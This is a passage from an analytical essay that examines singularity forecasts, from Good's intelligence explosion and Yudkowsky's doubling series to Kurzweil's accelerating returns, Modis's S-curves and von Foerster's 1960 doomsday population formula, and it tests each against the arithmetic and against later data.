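Training pushes the dates later, because researchers can't wait thirty years for a machine to learn. To fit thirty years of learning into three months, they need a computer 120 times as fast as the brain, which takes about seven more doublings, or ten years at Bostrom's slower rate. They also need to try many designs that fail. Blue Gene/L, which passed Moravec's figure for the brain in 2005, would have needed about 2,400 years to do the calculations used to train GPT-4. A machine at Bostrom's upper bound would have needed more than six years.

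Moravec saw part of this in 1998. He predicted that big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would work through large sets of training examples, and that the makers would then copy the results into every robot they sold. He didn't include the computing power for this training in his forecast, but the forecast happened to allow for it because it required the power of one brain to be affordable. When $1,000 buys that much power, $20 million buys roughly the power of 20,000 brains, which is plenty for training. Bostrom's dates had no such margin because they were for the first supercomputer to equal a brain.

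Moravec misjudged what people would pay. He thought nobody would spend $20 million on computing to make a single artificial human. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A company can justify this because millions of customers help cover the cost and, as Moravec had observed about robots, what one machine learns can be copied to every other machine.

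## Why did they expect superhuman machines soon after human-level ones?

A machine with the abilities of one person would be useful, but it wouldn't end human history. Vinge, Yudkowsky and others expected such a machine to lead quickly to far more capable ones, because it could do research on better machines and would think faster as computers got faster.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, described the process in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He said that once people had a machine that was good enough, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race.

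His better-known version dates from 1965, though the printed volume is dated 1966. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

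Good left one step unstated. Suppose people build the best machine they can, and it is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design a machine better than any they could build, including itself. The new machine is an even better designer, so it can design a better one in turn. The improvements can continue endlessly, but the argument doesn't establish how large they are or how long each one takes. If the gains shrink fast enough, they add up to very little.

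Good's 1965 definition compares the machine with "any man", but no single person designs a modern chip. Thousands of specialists do it together, using tools that other specialists built. A machine could outdo each of them individually without matching the whole industry. It might make up the difference by running as many copies of itself as there are specialists, but it would then need a great many computers. The definition also starts from a machine that is already far beyond people, so it gives no reason to expect human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence.

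### Doublings in two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky supplied a timetable in his essay "Staring into the Singularity", which he announced to the Extropians and other readers when he was seventeen. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, called the essay "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth" and urged readers to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. Five years later he published a revised version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001).

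The essay opens with a question: if computing speed doubles every two years, what happens when computer-based AIs do the research? Yudkowsky reasoned that the doubling really takes two years of work, and that for a mind running on a computer these are two years of its own subjective time. Two years after AIs reach human level, their speed doubles. They can now do two years' thinking in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes one year, and the ones after that take six months, three months and six weeks. The total is

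2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years.

Each term is half the one before, so the sum approaches four years but never exceeds it. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes. By the end of the fourth year, the speed would be infinite. Papworth (2005) reposted the opening on her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, including Yudkowsky's date of 2021. He got that date by combining the hardware trend with an estimate of the brain's processing power, much as Moravec and Bostrom did.

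The calculation assumes that only thinking speed limits research, but chip designers also have to wait for factories and test results. Suppose half of the original two years is thinking and half is waiting. The thinking time halves with each doubling but the waiting stays at one year, so the doublings take 2 years, then 1½, then 1¼, and never less than one. Twenty doublings would take about 22 years, instead of the 40 that human researchers would need. If waiting accounts for only a tenth of the original two years, each doubling eventually takes about ten weeks, and the first ten take about five and a half years in total. Any fixed delay prevents the speed from becoming infinite, but a short one would still allow very rapid change.

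Yudkowsky also assumed that computers can keep getting faster without reaching a physical limit. His calculation is about speed, so even if it were right, it would show only that Vinge's "weak superhumanity" comes quickly.

### When each improvement is harder to find

The doubling series also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. A simple equation shows how much depends on this. Let S be the speed of the machine researchers, and let k be a constant that sets the initial pace. If the machines do all the research and every doubling takes equal thought, their proportional growth rate is itself proportional to S, so

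dS/dt = kS².

With a starting speed of 1, the solution is S = 1/(1 − kt), which reaches infinity at time 1/k. If the speed is at first growing at a rate that would double it every two years, it reaches infinity after about 2.9 years. Yudkowsky's total is four years because his researchers get faster computers only at the end of each doubling, while in the equation they benefit from every small gain immediately.

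Now suppose that the thought needed for a doubling grows in proportion to S to the power h. The equation becomes

dS/dt = kS²⁻ʰ.

If h is below 1, the speed still reaches infinity at a finite date, but later. If h equals 1, the difficulty rises exactly as fast as the researchers speed up, so the speed grows exponentially. If h is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. The table shows the same thing in Yudkowsky's stepwise form, with no delays for factories.

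| Thought needed for each doubling | First four doublings (years) | Time for ten doublings | What happens in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| 1.5 times the last | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 7.5 years | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| Twice the last | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | Steady exponential growth |
| Three times the last | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 227 years | Ever slower growth |

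So improvements can get considerably harder to find without stopping an explosion. It stops only if the difficulty at least doubles each time the researchers double their speed. Several people in the 1998 exchange that Hanson organised argued about whether it does, which is a question about the history of research.

### Hanson and More against a sudden jump

Hanson thought many people pictured an engineer whose job is to make itself 1% smarter. They assumed the job stays equally hard as the engineer improves, so its intelligence explodes. He expected the job to get harder because people make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers get more productive with practice, but at a slowing rate. Intelligence test scores rose greatly over the twentieth century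 without accelerating. And for decades computers had made engineers much "smarter" without speeding up Moore's law, because their design tasks had also got harder.

His last example bears most directly on the doubling series, and economists have since quantified it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. That period contains about 21 doublings at one every two years, so each took about 15% more researchers than the last, far below the 100% increase needed to prevent an explosion. With a 15% increase each time, Yudkowsky's series would still end in under five years.

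But these researchers also had much better computers than their predecessors, and a count of people leaves that out. If the computers had doubled each engineer's output every two years, the work needed for a doubling would have more than doubled each time, and the predicted explosion wouldn't happen. If the computers contributed little, the 15% figure is about right. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers having to work with computers from 1998, or having sealed computers from ten years in the future. He guessed, noting that he didn't work at Intel, that their rate of progress wouldn't fall to the 1998 level in the first case or rise tenfold in the second. If he was right, human thinking was probably the main limit, which helps his case because an AI doing the research would remove that limit.

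Hanson also objected on economic grounds that a faster or smarter mind lowers the cost of some kinds of production, which increases output once. He saw no reason for growth to be permanently faster afterwards. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a single improvement in intelligence is enough to speed up growth permanently, but it doesn't refute the feedback loop, in which each increase in output funds the next improvement. Hanson accepted that growth might speed up as the world economy got larger, but he thought this had been happening for thousands of years and gave no grounds for expecting anything faster than the historical trend.

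Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, was more sceptical about the jump to superintelligence than about human-level AI. He noticed that most people Vinge had talked to held the opposite view. They found human-level machines hard to believe in, but readily accepted that superhuman ones would soon follow if those were built. More had no doubt that somebody would eventually build a machine with human-level intelligence, and he agreed that a faster computer would make it think faster. But it would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. He also argued that cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and hadn't made themselves any smarter. An AI might think faster than one scientist, but a community of scientists could get the same advantage by dividing up the work. More thought that without better ideas about intelligence, the step to a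 superior kind of mind might take years, decades or even centuries.

He also doubted that a superintelligence would change the world overnight, because it would need money and the cooperation of people and companies that work at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before economists could see much effect on productivity. Instead, More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist in the group, added that as knowledge grows, each project needs specialists from more fields, which makes it hard for a small group to get far ahead of everyone else.

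Vinge argued for a very fast transition mostly by analogy. Evolution adapts animals over many generations, while humans can solve problems thousands of times faster by imagining the consequences of an action. He expected minds that could simulate those consequences on computers to shorten the timescale again. He hoped for a slow transition, which he said would be much safer.

In his reply to More, Vinge offered a better argument against the Singularity than most sceptics had made. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it had obviously never been going to happen. The analyst might cite "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips would produce only steady progress in what computers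 can do. Vinge didn't claim that this was true, but suggested watching how people built large systems. If they kept to deterministic software engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable, biological methods, and if in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems were best described in biological terms, the Singularity was probably on its way. Large neural networks began to take over AI research in 2012, fourteen years later. The sign Vinge described had appeared, but it shows only that one obstacle to the Singularity was overcome.

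### Yudkowsky's reply to More

Yudkowsky considered More's doubt the best objection raised in the exchange. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), which he described as "a series of educated guesses", he tried to work out where a self-improving AI might get stuck.

Yudkowsky first argued that a machine with all the human abilities would be more than human-level, since it would also have the strengths of an ordinary computer. He imagined Kasparov with Deep Blue inside his head. Kasparov could wonder how to get his queen to a certain square, lose consciousness for a fraction of a second while the machine checked a million moves, and then consider only the dozen most promising positions. An AI could also have the equivalent of a visual cortex for computer code. People program without one, which Yudkowsky compared to learning geometry without being able to picture shapes. So by the time an AI matched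 people in everything else, it would program far better than the people who built it.

This is a strong answer to More's comparison with cognitive scientists, who can't read or edit their own brains. It also suggests that "human-level" is a poor name for a stage, because a machine will surpass people at different tasks in different years. Yudkowsky accepted that the machine might be worse than a person at some kinds of thinking but make up for it with its computing advantages.

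He then described the loop in terms of three quantities. Power is the computing available to the AI, efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from that power, and intelligence is what it uses to improve its own efficiency. If a gain in intelligence improves efficiency enough to raise intelligence by at least as much again, the process sustains itself. If the further gain is much smaller, the AI gets stuck until it acquires more power or a better design. Yudkowsky expected the AI to get stuck before it reached human level, when it could speed up its own code but couldn't yet understand its overall architecture. His precedent was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb but couldn't program itself to work in new domains. Yudkowsky thought an AI that got past that barrier would quickly pass human level.

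He seriously considered that he might be wrong. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might be a sign of a general barrier at that level. If so, he wrote, it would be reasonable to guess that AIs would stop in "the same place as all the other sentients". He answered that human brains had never been able to redesign themselves. Genes and embryonic growth wire the brain, without any input from the person's intelligence. Brains had also stopped growing because extra neurons use a lot of energy. Neither fact is evidence about what would happen to a mind that could redesign itself.

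Yudkowsky thought the length of any pause would depend on how much computing power the first AI needed. If programmers were clumsy, they might need a hundred times the power of a brain to produce a crude AI. Once the AI learned to use its hardware as efficiently as a brain does, its old level of intelligence would take up only 1% of the machine, and it could use the other 99% to become more intelligent. If programmers were unusually skilled, the AI might reach human level on a tenth of a brain's power. It would then have no spare hardware, and computing power might have to double two or three more times before it got past human level. Yudkowsky put the upper limit at ten years. He gave no calculation, and it is hard to see what he could have based one on, since the limit depends on how steeply self-improvement gets harder. So he showed that More's "decades or even centuries" wasn't the only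 reasonable expectation, but he didn't rule it out.

### Walsh's objections

The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected superhuman machines in 30 or 40 years, between about 2046 and 2056, but rejected the idea of runaway self-improvement. He thought that people might have to painstakingly program much of the machines' intelligence themselves.

He first pointed out that many supporters of the Singularity argue only for exponential growth, which never becomes infinite at a finite date. A mathematical singularity requires growth like 1/(1 − t), the form the doubling series takes. Whether intelligence grows exponentially also depends on how you measure it, because the same growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

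A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, used chess ratings to argue against Good. The ratings of the best programs rose in an almost straight line for more than thirty years, although computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially. But the Elo scale used in chess is itself close to logarithmic. A player rated 100 points above another expects to score 64%, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by about the same factor. Steady gains in rating can look like Vinge's logarithmic law at work, but they are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Neither scale measures how much more research a better machine can do, which matters more for an intelligence explosion.

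Walsh also described how an AI could keep improving forever without ever exceeding twice its original intelligence. Its first redesign might add half its original intelligence, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Yudkowsky had applied the same halving series to the time between improvements instead of their size, and so got an explosion in intelligence. Walsh thought AI usually showed diminishing returns, with easy gains at the start and great difficulty afterwards. He quoted Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, on the "complexity brake", the tendency of a science to need ever more specialised knowledge as it advances.

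Some of his other arguments are weaker. Computers can't solve certain problems efficiently however fast they get, and physical laws limit any machine, but Walsh agreed that there was no reason to think human intelligence is near those limits. A machine could far surpass any person before reaching them. His argument that nothing special need happen at human level is stronger. Good's argument requires a machine good enough to improve the design of machines, and the ability needed for that could be well above or below an average person's.

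Walsh thought one of the strongest objections was that getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning. As of 2016, neural networks had made dramatic progress at recognising speech and images, but this had done nothing to improve the methods used to train them. Human researchers had made all the improvements to those methods by hand.

### AI in AI research

It had stopped being true by May 2025, when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which the company's Gemini language models propose programs and an automatic test selects the best. According to the company, AlphaEvolve sped up one of the central calculations in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. A model had improved the process that produces its successors, but the gain was small, and people chose the problem and wrote the test.

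These figures are Google DeepMind's own, and outside checks would be useful because people can badly misjudge how fast they work with AI tools. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown itself is out of date.

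Automating part of the work also speeds up research less than you might expect. Suppose machines do a share s of the research instantly and at no cost, while people do the rest at their old speed. The research then goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. If machines do a quarter of the work, the pace rises to about 1.33 times the old one, and they would have to do half the work to double it. The actual speedup could be larger than the formula gives, because cheap machine labour also lets a company try things it would never have paid people to do.

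The formula describes research that people and machines share, whereas Yudkowsky's series starts only when machines do all of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) addressed that later stage by comparing how fast AI software has been improving with how fast the research effort behind it has been growing, measured roughly by the number of human researchers in the field. It finds that the software has probably improved faster than the effort has grown, which means that each doubling has needed less than twice the work of the last. That puts AI software on the explosive side of the line described above. The paper concludes that the first systems able to automate AI development completely could produce dramatically better ones within months, even without more computers.

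The estimate's weak point is that it measures research effort by the number of AI researchers. The computing power available for their experiments grew much faster than their number did. If the experiments contributed as much as the people, effort rose more steeply than the head count and the estimate is too optimistic. The paper itself treats a fixed supply of computing power as one of the main obstacles. Machine researchers that think a hundred times faster would still share the same computers for their experiments and would have to wait for each new model to finish training.

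## Does history speed up towards a date?

Moravec and Bostrom projected one technology a few decades ahead, but others made a bolder argument from the whole of history. Kurzweil held that progress has been accelerating since life began and would become too fast for people to follow during the twenty-first century. Physicists and economists found a similar acceleration in world population and output, and some calculated the year in which it would have to end.

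A hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate rises with size, reaches infinity on a definite date, but as Walsh pointed out, an exponential curve never does. Kurzweil's curves were exponential, so he had to base his date on something other than the point where they became infinite.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil treated biological evolution and technology as a single process that builds on its own results. The first cells took billions of years to evolve. DNA then preserved successful designs, evolution sped up, and by the Cambrian period major changes took only tens of millions of years. Humans used each generation of tools to make the next. Engineers drew the first computers on paper, but by 2001 they were designing new ones on computers. Kurzweil added a second feedback, in which people spend more on a technology as it becomes more useful, and the extra money speeds up its development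 further.

He put both feedbacks into equations for computing. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and assume that computing power is proportional to W. If knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing power in use, then

dW/dt = cW,

and knowledge grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, at a rate a, the equation becomes

dW/dt = c·eᵃᵗ·W.

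Its solution is a double exponential, a curve whose doubling time keeps getting shorter. Kurzweil made a small mistake in writing out this solution, but the curve he fitted to a century of data on computers was a true double exponential.

The equations assume that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, W. Suppose instead that each advance needs more computing than the last, in proportion to W to the power h. With constant spending, knowledge then grows only as a power of time, which is slower than any exponential. It grows exponentially, at the rate a/h, only as long as spending grows exponentially at the rate a. Chip research, with its ever larger teams, looks more like this second case. A steady exponential in the data is therefore weak evidence that technology drives its own growth.

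Kurzweil knew that no single technology improves forever. Each one follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as engineers reach its limits. In an essay reissued to celebrate the fifteenth anniversary of his book, Kurzweil (2020) described how one curve leads to the next. As a technology matures, companies put more money into finding a successor, which has usually already found a small market. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, and by then transistors were selling well in portable radios. A chain of S-curves can therefore add up to exponential growth.

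Critics answered that exponential growth always ends when resources run out, as it does for rabbits that reach a new habitat. Kurzweil replied that an evolving technology depends mainly on the tools it has already produced and the variety of its surroundings, and that neither of these runs out. He accepted that matter and energy set a limit, but didn't expect anyone to approach it before 2100.

The chain of S-curves explains how growth can outlast one technology, but not why the next one should arrive on time or improve as fast. Since growth in computing per dollar slowed, no successor to flat chips has restored the yearly doubling of the 1990s.

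### Where the 20,000 years come from

Kurzweil's most striking number is that people will see 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the rate of the year 2000. It follows from his claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. By 2010 the rate is 2, by 2020 it is 4, and by 2100 it is 1,024. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches at its end, the total is

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

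Counting each decade at its starting rate gives half as much, 10,230 years. Both methods treat the rate as if it jumped once a decade. If it rises smoothly, the total is 10/ln 2 × 1,023, or about 14,760 years.

The 2001 essay doesn't set out this sum, but Kurzweil's other figures show which method he used. He wrote that a century of progress would take 25 years. If each decade is counted at its closing rate, the first contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the next five years, at a rate of 8, another 40, for a total of 100. *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2005), a summary of a talk, gives a figure for the next 90 years that also fits closing rates.

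| Quantity, at the rate of 2000 | Kurzweil | Closing rates | Smooth growth | Opening rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed for 100 years of progress | 25 years | 25 years | 30 years | 34 years |
| Progress in the next 90 years | 10,000 years | 10,220 years | 7,370 years | 5,110 years |
| Progress in the 21st century | 20,000 years | 20,460 years | 14,760 years | 10,230 years |
| Progress in the 20th century | 25 years, later 20 | 20 years | 14 years | 10 years |

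Using closing rates overstates progress, because it treats a whole decade as moving at a speed reached only on its last day. This matters little to the argument, since a factor of two equals one decade of doubling. The summary of the talk contains a bigger mistake. It equates the next 90 years with "the last 10,000 years", but by Kurzweil's arithmetic all of history up to 2000 contains only about 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate.

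*How Much Progress?*, a short post on the blog of Princeton's CITP, uses that consequence to argue against him. A quantity that has always doubled every ten years gains as much in the latest decade as in all the time before. So the decade from 1992 to 2002 would have to match everything people achieved from a million years BC to 1992, including farming, writing and modern medicine.

Kurzweil had a partial answer, because he thought the doubling time had been longer in the past, which leaves more of the total progress in earlier centuries. But he put the whole twentieth century at only 25 years of progress, and with smooth growth about seven of those fall in the 1990s. Few historians would say that nearly 30% of the century's progress came in its last decade.

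A deeper problem is that progress in general has no unit. Kurzweil used "paradigm shift rate" to mean how often one approach replaces another, and wrote that such shifts now took only a few years. If the rate doubled every decade, a shift that took five years in 2000 would take less than two days in 2100. Kurzweil accepted such consequences because he expected much faster minds to do the work, but he offered no way to count the shifts.

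Productivity, the value of what people produce in an hour, is the closest thing economists measure to the pace of progress. TCS Daily (2005) linked Kurzweil's doubling to the growth of American productivity, which had averaged about 3.8% a year from 2001 to 2004. A passage discussed at Econlib (2005) forecast that if productivity grew by 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005, it would grow by 7% a year in the decade to 2015 and by 14% a year in the decade to 2025. One reader there suspected that the recent gains came partly from deregulation and tax cuts, which can happen only once.

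That forecast implied that American workers would produce about seven times as much per hour in 2025 as in 2005. They actually produced about 1.4 times as much, with productivity growing by roughly 1.5% a year in the first decade and a little under 2% in the second. Kurzweil could say that official statistics miss much of the benefit of better and cheaper digital goods, and economists agree that they miss some. But for the forecast to be right, the missing benefit would have to be several times larger than everything the statistics record.

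### Fifteen lists of great events

As evidence from deep history, Kurzweil's 2005 book charts major events from fifteen lists, whose compilers include the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The chart plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line from the formation of the galaxy to the internet.

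A straight line at 45 degrees on such a chart means that the gap after each event is a fixed share of the time from that event to the present. If the share is a half, events fall 1,024 years ago, then 512, 256 and so on, with infinitely many before today. This is hyperbolic growth in which the rate of events becomes infinite on the date the chart is drawn, so a chart like this drawn in 1900 would have pointed to 1900.

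Kurzweil's wording makes it easy to confuse the two kinds of growth in the same way. He claimed that people would match the achievements of the twentieth century in fourteen years from 2000, and then again in seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess continues the halving, which he considers absurd. The intervals of 14, 7, 3½ and so on add up to 28 years, so progress would become infinite in 2028. If the rate of progress instead doubled smoothly every ten years, successive blocks of 20 years' progress would take about 12½, 6½, 4½ and 3½ years. These intervals start out much like Bess's, but they shrink more slowly and their total grows without limit.

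*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* fits a hyperbola to the same events without fixing the end date in advance, and the best fit reaches infinity in about 2029. The paper interprets this date as a turning point after which the pace of change slows, and finds little reason to expect a technological explosion then.

Critics objected that people who compile such lists know and care more about recent events. This alone could produce the line. A historian who picks the most important event from the last ten years, another from the ninety years before, another from the nine hundred before that, and so on, will get close to a straight line whatever happened in history.

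Kurzweil replied that he had used fifteen lists for this reason, and most of their compilers had no interest in a Singularity. That answers the suspicion that he chose events to suit his theory, but it doesn't remove a bias the compilers share. They all looked back from the late twentieth century, and most were tracing the path that led to humans.

The lists also agree less about recent history than the chart suggests. The museum's list ends with the voyage of Columbus, and the list by the cosmologists John Barrow and Joseph Silk ends with *Homo sapiens*. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis lists five milestones in the last 500 years, from the Renaissance to the internet. The chart's final steep stretch depends on lists like his. The compilers even disagree about dates, with one list putting the invention of writing 40,000 years ago and another 6,300 years ago. Modis (2005), in *The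 Singularity Myth*, complained that Kurzweil hadn't checked his data carefully or estimated the uncertainties.

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, counted events differently and found a decline. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), he took about 7,200 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. Innovation per person peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations a year for every billion people, roughly the level of 1600. Kurzweil dismissed the list as arbitrary and said that arbitrary measures give meaningless results, though his own chart was also compiled from lists.

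Kurzweil could have objected to dividing by population, because his law concerns the pace of progress as a whole, which can rise while the rate per person falls. But Huebner's figures don't support his law on that basis either. The world had about eleven times as many people in 2005 as in 1600, so the same rate per person means about eleven times as many innovations a year. At that pace, the yearly number took more than a century to double, whereas Kurzweil claimed a doubling every ten years for recent times. Huebner's count may miss a great deal, since a history book has room for only some recent inventions and nobody yet knows which will matter. It still contradicts the claim that any reasonable list shows the same acceleration.

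### How Kurzweil reached 2045

Even a perfect exponential curve couldn't have given Kurzweil a year for the Singularity. He described it as the nearly vertical part of the curve, but where the curve looks vertical depends on the scale of the graph. Computing power plotted up to 2000 on an ordinary scale seems to take off in the 1990s, but those same years look flat if the graph extends to 2050. Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, argued on his blog The Technium that someone on an exponential curve will always seem to be standing just before the explosion. Kurzweil conceded in 2001 that growth rates would remain finite and that any sudden break would exist only from the viewpoint of unenhanced humans.

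So he chose a threshold. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page from a research project on AI forecasting, reconstructs the calculation in the 2005 book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations a second.
2. The world spends about $10¹² a year on computing by then, enough for a billion such machines. Together they perform 10²⁶ calculations a second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all human brains combined.
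3. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations a second. The machines built in a single year then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil considered the third step a profound enough change to call the Singularity. He gave no special reason for choosing a factor of a billion. A threshold of equality with humanity would have put the date in the early 2030s. On his curve, each further factor of a thousand takes about four years, so a factor of a million gives roughly 2041 and a trillion roughly 2049. The choice of threshold has a fairly small effect on the date because the assumed growth is so fast. If computing per dollar doubles every two and a half years instead, each factor of a thousand takes 25 years and the choice matters much more.

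Like the dates for human-level machines, this date is based on hardware. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil argued for fast progress in software without measuring it in years. He assumed that understanding of the brain also grows exponentially, an assumption Paul Allen attacked with his "complexity brake" argument.

Kurzweil later kept the year but described a different event. According to the publisher's summary of his 2024 book, people will be able to connect their brains to AI by 2045 and make themselves a million times more intelligent.

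### Does the curve bend?

Modis had worked on the timing of great events before Kurzweil's book appeared, and he drew the opposite conclusion. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he took thirteen lists of milestones and assumed that the milestones were about equally important, so that closer spacing meant faster growth in complexity. He fitted both an exponential curve and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. The logistic curve fitted better, and on that curve the rate of change had already peaked and would now decline.

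A quantity X that follows a logistic curve obeys

dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M),

where M is its final ceiling. While X is small compared with M, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the growth looks exponential. In Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he worked out when the difference shows. At 13% of the ceiling, the exponential has overshot the S-curve by about 15%, which most people would notice. He inferred that a process already having a serious effect on society has at most about a factor of ten left to grow.

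The inference also requires that nothing below a tenth of its final size can matter much. Modis based this on an analogy with seedlings, which rabbits can eat until the plants reach a certain height. Computing is a clear counterexample. Banks and airlines already depended on computers in 1980, when, on Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 bought less than a ten-thousandth as much computing as it did in 2000.

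His answer to the chain of S-curves was better. Such a chain often follows a larger S-curve, with steps that get bigger and then smaller. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. But the number of stable elements and the size of Italy limited these totals from the start. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on technology as a whole, except physical limits that are very far away.

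Estimating the ceiling from the curve itself doesn't work well before growth has slowed. In Modis's chapter, the S-curve for world population from 1900 to 2009 levels off during this century. When he used data from the past two thousand years instead, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in about the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way.

Several of the slowdowns he predicted in 2012 didn't happen. He expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% to 33% in ten years, but by 2022 it was more than 60%. He expected American economic growth to weaken steadily after 2013, but it was slightly faster over the next decade than in the one before. He thought transistor counts could grow at most eightfold. His latest example, an Intel processor, had 3.1 billion transistors, and an Nvidia graphics chip had 80 billion in 2022.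 His main example was American oil production, which had followed an S-curve for over a century. Then companies learned to extract oil from shale, and annual production rose far past its 1970 peak, as Kurzweil's theory of successive technologies would lead you to expect.

Modis had a stronger case against Kurzweil on the milestones. Twenty years after his 2002 paper, he published an update noting that the exponential curve had predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. He saw none, while the logistic curve predicted the next one for about 2033. But Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted AI as a milestone comparable to the internet, several years before the logistic date, and moved the next one to 2050–2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, still places the peak at about the present. The result depends heavily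 on his judgement of what counts as a milestone, and someone who counted smartphones or gene editing could have argued that the exponential still held.

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied chained S-curves to AI alone, fitting them to yearly totals of well-known AI systems and research papers. They estimate that the current wave grew fastest in about 2024 and will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers make a fundamental breakthrough. Kurzweil's argument relies on such breakthroughs. Counts of systems and papers are also a poor measure of how capable the systems are, since a field can publish fewer papers while its best system improves faster.

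### Infinity on Friday 13 November 2026

The population argument is older than Kurzweil's, and it has an exact date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They fitted estimates of world population over two thousand years with the formula

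N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)⁰·⁹⁹,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. To a good approximation, you divide 179 billion by the number of years left until late 2026. The population doubles whenever the remaining time halves, and at the end it is infinite. The authors put the uncertainty at about five and a half years. They were having some fun, since 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, but they defended the formula seriously.

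They attributed the accelerating growth to cooperation. In most species, growth slows as a larger population competes for food. But people can communicate, share techniques and work together against the dangers of nature, so a larger population can support faster growth. In the formula, doubling the population roughly quadruples the number of people added each year. The authors joked that people's descendants would die of crowding rather than hunger, and proposed that societies control their birth rates.

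The table compares the formula with United Nations figures for the start of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% | 1% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% | 0.8% |

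For about thirty-five years the world had more people than the formula gave, so anyone who looked only at the totals could have thought it was working. But in the mid-1970s growth fell below the rate the formula required, two decades before the population itself fell below the formula's figure. By 2020 that figure was more than three times the actual population.

For most of history, better techniques produced more food, more food kept more children alive, and more people came up with more techniques. This feedback failed in the twentieth century, when people who grew richer began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people. The United Nations now expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

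### A later date from the same kind of curve

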